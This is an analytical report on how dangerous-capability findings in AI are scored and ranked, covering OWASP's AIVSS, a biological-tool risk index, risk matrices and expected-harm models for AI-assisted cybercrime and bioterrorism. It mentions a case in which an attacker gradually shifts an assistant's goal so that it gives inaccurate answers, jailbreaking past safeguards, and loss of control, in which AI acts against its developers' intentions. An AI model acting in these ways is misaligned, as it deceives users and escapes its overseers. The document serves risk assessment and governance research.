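**AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor**

OWASP uses "uplift" to mean the increase in the score, not the uplift a model gives its user. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

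In one of OWASP's worked cases, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal over many conversations, until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting anyone. OWASP calculates the score for this case in four steps.

1. The CVSS score is 2.1, which is low, because the attack takes skill, needs active user interaction and does limited damage.
2. Autonomy gets 0.5. Language, context, variability, opacity, memory and self-modification get 1 each, and everything else gets 0, so the factor sum is 6.5.
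3. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
4. With no mitigation, the final score is (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1.

AIVSS has four severity bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical from 9.0. The flaw has moved from Low to High. In such cases OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because the deployment contributes more of the risk than the flaw does. Reporting the score's parts is useful because the total alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

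The uplift also narrows the range of scores, because it raises each CVSS score by a share of its distance from 10. In OWASP's ten worked cases, that share is at least 63%. The CVSS scores in those cases range from 2.1 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0.

| Severity band | Cases under CVSS | Cases under AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
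| Low | 1 | 0 |

OWASP's method barely changes the order of the ten flaws in its own examples, although OWASP expects it to reorder findings significantly. It separates two flaws that have equal CVSS scores and reverses the order of only one pair. In that pair, a flaw that spreads errors between agents rises from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtakes an impersonation attack, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both are now rated Critical, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent. The method's main effect on these ten flaws is to reduce the number of levels in the list from four to two.

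The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. Multiplying by 0.67 means that no flaw with strong mitigations can score above 6.7, so even the worst becomes Medium. The result can fall below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor. In one worked case, the central controller has a CVSS score of 9.4 but would get 6.7 with strong mitigations. OWASP says that 0.67 is provisional, and it counts mitigations as strong only if they have been validated and work reliably under real conditions. Still, a single judgement about the mitigations can matter more than everything else in the assessment.

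The formula also gives odd results when the CVSS score is low. If developers fixed the assistant's flaw completely, so that its CVSS score fell to zero, the formula would still give 10 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 6.3. They would presumably remove the flaw from the list, but the example shows that much of the score describes the agent in general and would be there with almost any flaw.

Like NVIDIA's formula, AIVSS doesn't account for how many people are harmed. A worked case in which an agent shuts down a city's water supply scores 9.2, lower than the 9.7 for a case in which malicious code in a software library takes over the computer that runs an agent. CVSS measures damage to computer systems, so the number of people without water doesn't affect the score.

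Three features of AIVSS would work well for dangerous-capability findings. It keeps the technical score separate from the adjustment for the deployment, defines what each rating means, and gives no credit for mitigations unless the assessor can show that they work. A scheme for capabilities would need a different starting score, such as a capability level for a specified threat model, and a different list of factors. Autonomy and tools matter for misuse as well as for security flaws, but reliance on natural language is on the AIVSS list because attackers can hijack an agent with words, which has little to do with whether the agent could help somebody make a weapon.

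### Colour ratings for biological tools

The Global Risk Index rates dangerous capabilities in AI-enabled biological tools. These are specialised models that scientists use for tasks such as protein design, rather than general chatbots. RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, created the index with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank.

In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) describes how the researchers defined eight categories of tool and found 1,131 examples. They narrowed these to 57 state-of-the-art tools, chosen to cover a range of tasks, designs and capabilities. They then assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its maturity and availability, and combined the results into a composite score. The capability ratings run from "very low" to "critical", according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*.

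Each tool falls into one of three groups based on its composite score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of Red and Amber tools, and Zakaria gives the percentages and the recommended responses.

| Rating | Tools | Share | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

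The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5% of the tools in the highest group, or 8 of the 13, were fully open source. The index counts availability as part of the risk, so it partly ranks deployments.

Zakaria names the two inputs but not the rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the ranking. For example, two hypothetical tools could each be scored from 1 to 5 on capability and availability. Fern scores 5 on capability but 1 on availability, because only its developers can use it. Moss scores 3 on both.

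| Rule | Fern | Moss | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest score | 5 | 3 | Fern |
| Take the average | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Multiply the scores | 5 | 9 | Moss |
| Keep the lowest score | 1 | 3 | Moss |

None of these rules is right for every purpose. Someone deciding which tools need strong protection against theft should probably worry about Fern first, but someone looking for tools that a stranger could misuse this week should look at Moss. A single colour can't serve both purposes, so it would help to publish the two scores next to it.

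Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which 57 tools it assessed. A public list of the most dangerous tools could help people who want to misuse them, but withholding the names prevents outsiders from scoring the same tools and comparing the results.

RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory, which will keep the assessments up to date. It plans to publish summaries on a public website and give trusted governments more detailed information. Software will search for new tools and do some of the initial screening before experts review them. RAND is also working on a calculator that will estimate a tool's risk after developers enter its characteristics and their deployment choices. This could be useful at the design stage, when a developer can still decide against releasing the weights. However, developers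 will supply the answers themselves and have an interest in a low score. RAND states that the calculator won't function as a safety certificate.

Reviewers can rank models without points. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes that they consider how many capabilities of concern a model has, how severe each one is, and how widely the abilities generalise. These are general criteria, and the paper deliberately gives no formula for combining them. This avoids false precision, but two reviewers could agree on every criterion and still rank two models differently.

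### The trouble with multiplying ranks

The general objection to these formulas is that most of their inputs are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distance between steps. Multiplying scores only makes sense if their ratios are meaningful. NVIDIA's table scores "high probability" as 4 and "medium probability" as 3, but nothing in it shows that high is exactly one-third more probable than medium.

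This wouldn't matter much if every reasonable set of numbers gave the same ranking. It often doesn't. Consider two hazards under NVIDIA's formula:

- Hazard A has a high probability and the middle value for everything else, so it scores 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16.
- Hazard B has a low probability, is permanent and rapid, and comes from a latent fault that is uniform. It scores 2 × (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 18.

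B ranks higher when the frequency values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Changing them to 1, 2, 4 and 8 keeps the labels in the same order and is arguably more realistic. A then scores 32 and B still scores 18, so the ranking reverses even though the hazards haven't changed.

Changing the point values can't reverse the ranking of two hazards if one is at least as bad as the other on every component and worse on at least one. NVIDIA's table allows 324 combinations of ratings, which make 52,326 possible pairs. Only 12,636 of those pairs (about 24%) meet this condition across the table's five components. In the other 76%, different point values could reverse the ranking, even if they kept the ratings within each component in the same order. Real hazards won't be spread evenly over the combinations, so these percentages could be different in practice.

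Multiplication also tends to underrate rare disasters. Many scales for probability and harm rise roughly tenfold with each level, because the quantities vary so widely. Suppose a scheme scores both from 1 to 5, where level 1 is a probability of 1 in 100,000 or one person harmed, and each further level is ten times greater.

| Hazard | Probability | People harmed | Points | Average number harmed |
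|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Level 1: 1 in 100,000 | Level 5: 10,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.1 |
| D | Level 2: 1 in 10,000 | Level 3: 100 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.01 |

D gets more points, although C is ten times worse on average. Because each level is a tenfold step, the designer should have added the levels, which corresponds to multiplying the real quantities. C would then score 6 and D would score 5, the correct order.

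Risk matrices have similar problems even though they may not contain any arithmetic. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell's colour gives a rating. In the best-known critique of them, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox argued that they can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. He also showed that a matrix can do worse than random ranking when more severe risks tend to be less likely.

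A small matrix shows how this happens. Suppose it has two levels for likelihood, divided at 50%, and two for harm, divided at 50 on a scale of 100. A risk that is low on both is green, and a risk that is high on one is yellow. A 40% chance of a harm of 45 is green, with an average harm of 18. A 10% chance of a harm of 60 is yellow, so the matrix ranks it higher, even though its average harm is only 6.

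Cox's condition probably holds for many dangerous-capability findings, since AI-assisted fraud is common and usually does limited harm, whereas a successful biological attack would be rare and could be catastrophic. Putting rare catastrophes first is still defensible because they are irreversible, but it should be a deliberate choice rather than a side effect of where the lines in a grid fall.

OWASP acknowledges part of the problem by warning users that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells them never to average scores from different findings, and to rely on the severity bands rather than small differences in the decimals. This is good advice, but it applies only after the calculation, which has already added and multiplied ordinal ratings. The bands also put 6.8 and 7.2 in different categories, even though those scores are much closer together than 7.0 and 8.9, which share one.

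### Would another assessor give the same score?

Even a perfect formula depends on ratings that people choose, and trained people often choose differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several parts of the score inconsistently, even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. CVSS has detailed guidance and years of use behind it, so new schemes for AI are unlikely to produce more consistent ratings without a lot of testing.

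AIVSS adds ten more judgements to the CVSS score, and a small disagreement about one of them can change the result. For the manipulated assistant, OWASP gives the agent 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goal. But OWASP's scoring guide reserves 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and execute code, and gives 0.5 to agents that can only update their own prompts or settings.

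A second assessor could reasonably choose 0.5. The factor sum would then be 6.0, the uplift 7.9 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 4.60, and the final score 6.7. This half-point difference on one of the ten factors would make the flaw Medium, where OWASP's assessor made it High, and OWASP tells users to act on the difference between those ratings.

NVIDIA's components leave even more room for interpretation. The "frequency" of a cyberattack hazard could mean how often people ask for help with an attack, how often the model provides it, or how often an attack succeeds. An assessor at a company with a strong filter might rate these three frequencies 4, 2 and 1, so the final score would vary by a factor of four depending on which one the assessor used.

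### What a coarse scale can still do

The best defence of these schemes is that many decisions don't need an exact ranking. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) bases its own risk tiers on capability, accessibility and potential consequences, and presents them as a heuristic for coordinating governance rather than a validated scoring system. Its tiers also depend on context, so the same capability can belong in different tiers. People who use tiers this way only need to agree roughly on which cases deserve attention.

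Zakaria presents the Global Risk Index as a way to choose biological tools for deeper assessment. Nobody is going to run a full set of tests on all 1,131 tools, and testing them in random order would waste most of the effort. Zakaria recommends that experts urgently test the 13 priority tools, which is a manageable number. If one of them turns out to be harmless, the mistake leads to only one unnecessary assessment.

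Rating a dangerous tool too low is worse than rating a tool too high, because a tool with a low rating may get no further attention. The 29 tools outside Red and Amber at least had a full assessment. The other 1,074 never received a composite score, so the shortlisting may have caused more error than the scoring. Testing a small random sample of the tools that the index left off the shortlist would give some idea of how many dangerous ones it misses.

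A coarse scale can also omit a factor that varies little between cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. A scale for those tools could ignore safeguards and lose very little. The same scale could not be used to distinguish Fable from Mythos, which differ only in safeguards and vetting.

A shared scale plausibly takes little effort to use, but the claim that it is consistent needs evidence, because people may mean different things by the same labels. Two assessors could score the same twenty findings separately and publish how often they agreed on the band. The designers could also recalculate the ranking using different point values in the same order. If two findings swap places in either test, listing them as tied would be more honest.

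## Can a test result be converted into expected harm?

Point scores can rank findings, but they can't show how much worse one is than another. Expected harm could, because its units, such as deaths or dollars per year, mean the same thing for every kind of finding. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the probability of each harmful outcome by the size of the harm and adds up the results.

Suppose one model adds a 10% annual chance of a cyberattack that costs $5 billion, and another adds a 0.01% annual chance of an epidemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $500 million a year for the first model and $1 billion a year for the second. The finding about the second model therefore ranks higher, even though the epidemic almost certainly won't happen in any given year.

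Multiplying probabilities by dollars is sound because both are real quantities, unlike the ranks in most scoring schemes. But the numbers are hard to find. A capability test doesn't measure how many criminals will use a model or how much damage they will do, so somebody has to estimate both.

### Limits on ability and limits on harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 is roughly a capability threshold, because it describes what someone with a basic technical background could do with a model, not how often anyone will try.

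A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, a regulator might require that a release not raise the annual probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than one in a million. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not happen more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

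Risk thresholds can use the same units for cyber and biological risks, which can help a developer spend its safety budget consistently. With a separate capability threshold for each, the developer might tolerate far more risk from one than from the other without realising. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk estimates would bring this benefit even without a threshold, so they would also help anyone who only wants a ranking.

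Harm estimates should measure the absolute increase in harm. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so a ranking by percentage uplift could put a trivial risk above a serious one. The estimate also depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI or one with today's models. If developers also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can treat its own contribution as small, and all of them may act more recklessly.

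Even perfect estimates wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that limits in other industries and countries for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

They object to relying on risk thresholds now mainly because the estimates are too unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions. This seems right, because testers can check whether a model has an ability much more easily than they can check a one-in-a-million probability.

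If every estimate of harm were ten times too high, the ranking would still be correct, but a developer might wrongly conclude that its model had crossed a threshold. The ranking goes wrong only when the errors differ between findings, and there is little reason to expect errors in cyber and biological estimates to match.

### Tiers of expected harm

In June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each tier should come with safeguards the developer has agreed to in advance. The tiers might be "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and a developer could use safeguards to move a system into a lower one. Analysts would estimate each safeguard's effect in the same units as the risk, so a developer could compare how much harm different safeguards prevent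 for their cost.

Caputo and colleagues give examples of how the tiers might work. A relatively insignificant harm might be acceptable at a probability of 85% but not at 95%, and a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% but not at 5%.

A single limit on expected harm can produce those four verdicts only if the serious harm is between about 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. If it were 1,000 times as bad, the system in the "acceptable" tier would have more than ten times the expected harm of the one in the "unacceptable" tier. With the insignificant harm counted as 1, a 1% chance of the serious harm gives an expected harm of 10, and a 95% chance of the insignificant harm gives 0.95.

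The percentages are only an illustration, and Caputo and colleagues want numbers for every category. But the example shows that plausible cut-offs can easily stop measuring expected harm. A regulator who wants a stricter or looser rule for catastrophes should say so openly.

The memo also recommends a safety buffer, so that a system just below a boundary goes into the higher tier. The buffer should be wider where measurements are less certain and where the possible harm is greater. A buffer is sensible for choosing safeguards, but it would distort a ranking because a poorly understood risk could move above a larger, well-understood one. A ranking should therefore use the estimates without the buffer and show the uncertainty separately.

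### From a hacking benchmark to dollars

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then apply it to hacking. Both papers come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The central formula has four factors:

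**Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

Here is an invented example for gangs that use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% |
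| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

No single factor rises by more than 60%, but the total triples, so the marginal risk is $40 million a year. A hacking test would give some evidence about the probability of success, but the change in that factor alone would have raised the damage only to $32 million.

The SaferAI researchers first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The researchers left out scenarios where they expected AI to make no real difference, so the nine aren't a fair sample of all cyberattacks.

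Next, they estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. This baseline uses historical data, mostly from the previous two or three years, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. The data are patchy because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

To estimate an attack's probability of success, the researchers break it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assume that the attacker has to succeed at every step. If the chances at three steps are 50%, 40% and 25%, each assuming success at the step before, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. Raising the last chance to 40% would give the 8% in the table.

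Two benchmarks provide the link to AI. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find flaws. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and pick five from each benchmark. They then ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. Anyone can then use a new model's benchmark score to look up an estimate of the damage.

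Converting a test result into expected harm takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. This scenario has ten factors because the researchers count the steps of the attack separately, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates. Each set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and made a second round of estimates.

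For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the final step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible totals. Multiplying the best guesses instead would be misleading when large losses are possible. Suppose the damage from an attack is equally likely to be $50,000, $200,000 or $2 million. The best guess might be the middle value, $200,000, but expected harm depends on the average, which is $750,000.

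### What the cyber study found

The study estimated that the best AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. At that time, the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Amateur phishing had the largest increase relative to its baseline. The estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks. None of the four factors consistently mattered most, so a ranking based only on the probability of success would have left out much of the increase.

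In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, with less room for extreme losses. In the earlier example, a simulated expert might replace the three possible losses with $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000. The middle value would stay the same, but the average would fall from $750,000 to $200,000. So the two decreases may result more from how Claude handles uncertainty than from how AI affects crime.

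The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. That might be because nobody knows how an AI that solves the hardest tasks would affect real crime. It could also be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a loss has no upper limit.

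Some experts were also much better than others at recognising their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, and the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

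The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together to calculate total harm. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each half the human experts', their total would be one-eighth as large. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

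Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help with relative comparisons, such as which risks to prioritise. Even relative comparisons may be unreliable for the scenarios with simulated experts. A tenfold underestimate would not change the ranking if it applied equally to every scenario, but the researchers could check the size of the underestimate in only one. If the simulated experts underestimate ransomware by a factor of ten and phishing by a factor of two, they could easily put the two in the wrong order.

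The totals also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified an open-weight model. The totals are therefore estimates of inherent risk. The formula could include a fifth factor for the probability that an attacker gets full access, but the researchers left it out because determined attackers could still jailbreak even the leading models. The researchers also left out any improvement in defences.

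### A model of bioterrorism

Cybercrime is common enough to provide some data. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempts a similar conversion for an event with almost no precedent, a lone terrorist or very small group deliberately causing an epidemic.

The model starts with two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. In another study, AI helps such people plan an attack well enough to satisfy a panel of judges. According to GovAI's online summary of the report, these results would imply a rise in the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. That is equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths, or $120 billion in damage, per year.

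The summary doesn't give the number of deaths per epidemic, but its other figures imply about two million. An increase of 0.5 percentage points means one extra epidemic every 200 years on average, so for this to add 10,000 deaths a year, each epidemic must kill about two million people (10,000 × 200). The annual figure is therefore an average over many years with no extra deaths and a rare year with millions. The cost works out at $12 million per death.

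In the full report, Righetti estimates that the probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add about 12,000 expected deaths, or $100 billion in damage, per year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The summary instead uses 0.1% and 0.6%, which match the median answers of the report's reviewers.

No trial has found the 10-point rise that the model assumes. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices on the core tasks, although too few people finished for it to rule one out.

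### How much of the increase comes from the test?

Righetti's model multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the background and resources to attempt an attack
- the share of them who could make the virus
- the share of those whom nobody would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- the number of people an epidemic would kill

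The first four have separate values for biology PhDs with laboratory experience, people with STEM degrees, and everyone else. If AI reached the level in the hypothetical tests, the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The probability of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than the PhDs are.

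The trial would provide evidence about only one of these changes, the higher success rate among people with STEM degrees. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the PhDs' success rate, multiply everyone else's by ten, and make people outside the PhD group twice as likely to try. Multiplying the report's central estimates, without running the simulation, shows how much each assumption adds.

| What changes | Annual probability of an epidemic |
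|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% |
| More people with STEM degrees succeed | 0.47% |
| More people in the other two groups succeed as well | 0.69% |
| People outside the PhD group also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

Only about a third of the total increase comes directly from the trial result. Almost half comes from the last row, an assumption about motivation that no capability test could check. The assumption may well be right, since people are more likely to attempt something if they think they will succeed. But two analysts could accept the same test result and disagree by a factor of three about how much risk it adds.

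### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed the model. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before making their own estimates, and he advised them to spend about five hours on the task. The table gives the median answers, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Annual probability before | Annual probability after | Expected deaths per year before | Expected deaths per year after |
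|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |
| The six subject experts | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |

A ranking by marginal risk would use the difference between the last two columns, which is 12,000 deaths a year for Righetti, 6,000 for the reviewers as a whole and 2,000 for the subject experts. The finding's rank would therefore vary greatly depending on whose answers were used. Righetti concludes that the reviewers' medians were similar to his own, which is true relative to the enormous ranges.

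The experts' medians are also inconsistent. The median probability of an epidemic triples, but median expected deaths rise by only 40%, although nothing in this scenario changes how deadly an epidemic would be. This can happen because the median answer to each question may come from a different expert. Calculating each expert's increase first and then taking the median of those increases would be better.

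Another problem is that the "expected deaths" in the table, 2,000 and 14,000, are the medians of Righetti's simulated outcomes, not the averages. If those outcomes follow a lognormal distribution, the lopsided shape he assumes for many of the inputs, the averages would be about four times higher. The increase would then be close to 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

The SaferAI study compares averages. Putting its results in the same list as Righetti's would mix different statistics under the same name and make the biological risk look about four times too small.

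### Can we estimate what has hardly ever happened?

An analyst who estimates that burglaries will double can check that estimate within a year or two. Checking a similar estimate for deliberate epidemics would take centuries. The chance of seeing none in 50 years would be 95% if the annual probability were 0.1%, and still 74% if it were 0.6%, so 50 years without one would barely help the analyst tell the two probabilities apart.

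Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that biology makes it harder to set a credible baseline and to measure how much AI improves on it. They pointed to uncertain data, conditions that vary from place to place, and laboratory work that depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence didn't support the popular concerns about AI and biological risk, and recommended analysing the whole chain of steps from an AI model to a harmful attack. Righetti's model does this, which helps to show how good the evidence is for each step. He considers the evidence strongest for the number of potential attackers and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for how many people would want to attack and whether their virus would work.

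With so little data, the results depend heavily on a few people. There were only eleven reviewers, and reading Righetti's draft may have pulled their answers towards his. An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group for forecasts without showing them his estimates, but that group had less information about the model. In the cyber study, about four in five of the invited experts declined, and those who accepted may not have been typical. More experts would make the median more stable, but they would still be relying on the same limited evidence and could all be wrong in the same direction.

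### When a benchmark runs out

SaferAI's method can't estimate the effect of an AI more capable than its benchmarks can measure. Two models that solve every task get the same expected damage, even if one is far more useful in a real attack. Mythos 5.1's 245 working exploits suggest that models have improved a lot since the scores of October 2025. Researchers could switch to a harder benchmark, but they would then need new estimates from the experts.

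The benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access), yet amateur phishing, which depends on it, had the largest increase of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts predicted that AI would help with writing personalised emails and researching victims. This is plausible, but solving hacking puzzles is only indirect evidence of either skill.

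### Harms that are hard to price

Comparing cyber and biological findings also requires converting deaths into dollars. SaferAI measures every cyber harm as economic damage, even though an attack on critical infrastructure could kill people. Righetti's full report values a life at about $8.75 million, while the figures in GovAI's summary imply $12 million. Suppose a biological finding implies 12,000 additional expected deaths a year and a cyber finding implies $120 billion in additional damage. The biological finding ranks second if a life is valued at $8.75 million, for a total of $105 billion, but first at $12 million, for a total of $144 billion.

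Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users, is much harder to convert into expected harm. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover it eventually, but Caputo and colleagues think its severity is difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. The probability is at least as uncertain. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 gives one million expected deaths a year, while 1 in 10 million gives 100. An analyst who used the first estimate would rank loss of control at the top, and one who used the second would rank it near the bottom.

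If nobody has ever carried out a particular kind of attack, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it can't show the effect of AI. The analyst has to guess directly how many attackers and attempts there will be.

For harms that are hard to quantify, Caputo and colleagues suggest describing a few representative scenarios. A system that could bring about a whole scenario would go into the highest tier, and one that showed only part of the harm would go into a lower tier. If even that is impossible, they would use tiers based on capabilities. This avoids inventing a number, but it also gives up a single scale. A finding in the top tier for loss of control can't be compared with $100 billion of cyber damage without a separate judgement about how the two relate.

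### Why publish numbers that may be wrong?

A figure like $120 billion looks more reliable than it is, and people may repeat it without the range. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce low estimates that look scientific. One remedy is to ask different assessors about each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily adjust their answer to get the desired total. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

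Murray and colleagues respond to the charge of false precision by arguing that publishing detailed numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. If one person calls a risk "significant" and another calls it "moderate", they may not disagree, and it is hard to tell what evidence would change either person's mind. Righetti makes a similar argument, and his report comes with an online calculator where readers can replace his assumptions with their own.

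This is a good argument for publishing the whole model but a weak one for publishing only the total. Righetti listed the assumption about people's willingness to attack separately, so a reader who rejects it can leave it out and get a probability of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. A reader given only the headline figure of 10,000 deaths can't make that adjustment.

Finding a disagreement is also easier than resolving it. In the methods paper, Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears in the annual figures, researchers will know to review the model. This could work well for cybercrime, where attacks are frequent and many victims report them. For bioterrorism, the annual figures are unlikely to resolve disagreements, so researchers will need better evidence about the individual steps, such as new laboratory trials.

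For now, the case for ranking findings by expected harm is strongest within cybercrime, especially if human experts estimate every scenario. Estimates for bioterrorism can show whether a capability deserves serious attention, since even the much smaller increase that subject experts estimated amounts to thousands of expected deaths a year. But they can't show whether that capability ranks just above or below a particular cyber finding.

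## Which features of a deployment should move a finding up or down?

A feature of a deployment should move a finding up or down only if it changes at least one of the four factors in SaferAI's expected-harm formula (attackers, attempts, probability of success and damage). The finding should move a lot only if that change is large.

| Feature | Factors it mainly changes | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
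| Access route | Attackers, success | Wider access lets in more attackers, and downloadable weights let them remove safeguards |
| User vetting | Attackers | Fewer attackers, though those who get through tend to be more skilled |
| Tools and autonomy | Attempts, success | Both rise |
| Scale of use | Attackers, attempts | Both rise |
| Internal use | All four | Fewer attackers, but often weaker safeguards and more valuable systems within reach |
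| Defences of likely targets | Success, damage | Both fall |
| Safeguards | Attempts, success | Both fall until someone gets round them |

A model might do harm without being asked to. For that risk, the running copies of the model replace the attackers in the formula, and an attempt is any occasion when a copy goes beyond its instructions.

One deployment feature can affect two findings about the same model very differently. If a developer removes a chatbot's internet access and code execution, the chatbot can no longer break into a network by itself, but it can still explain a laboratory technique. A single "deployment score" applied to all of a model's findings will therefore be wrong for some of them.

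### Environment, source and capability

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses each threat as a combination of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. For example, a criminal gang (the source) might use a model's ability to write exploits (the capability) on a public service that can run code (the environment). Removing any one of the three removes that threat.

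The framework then sorts models into three zones. Red lines mark outcomes nobody should tolerate, and yellow lines are early warnings based on scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

| Zone | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Deploy in a controlled way, with stronger safeguards |
| Red | Suspend development or deployment until the risk is low enough |

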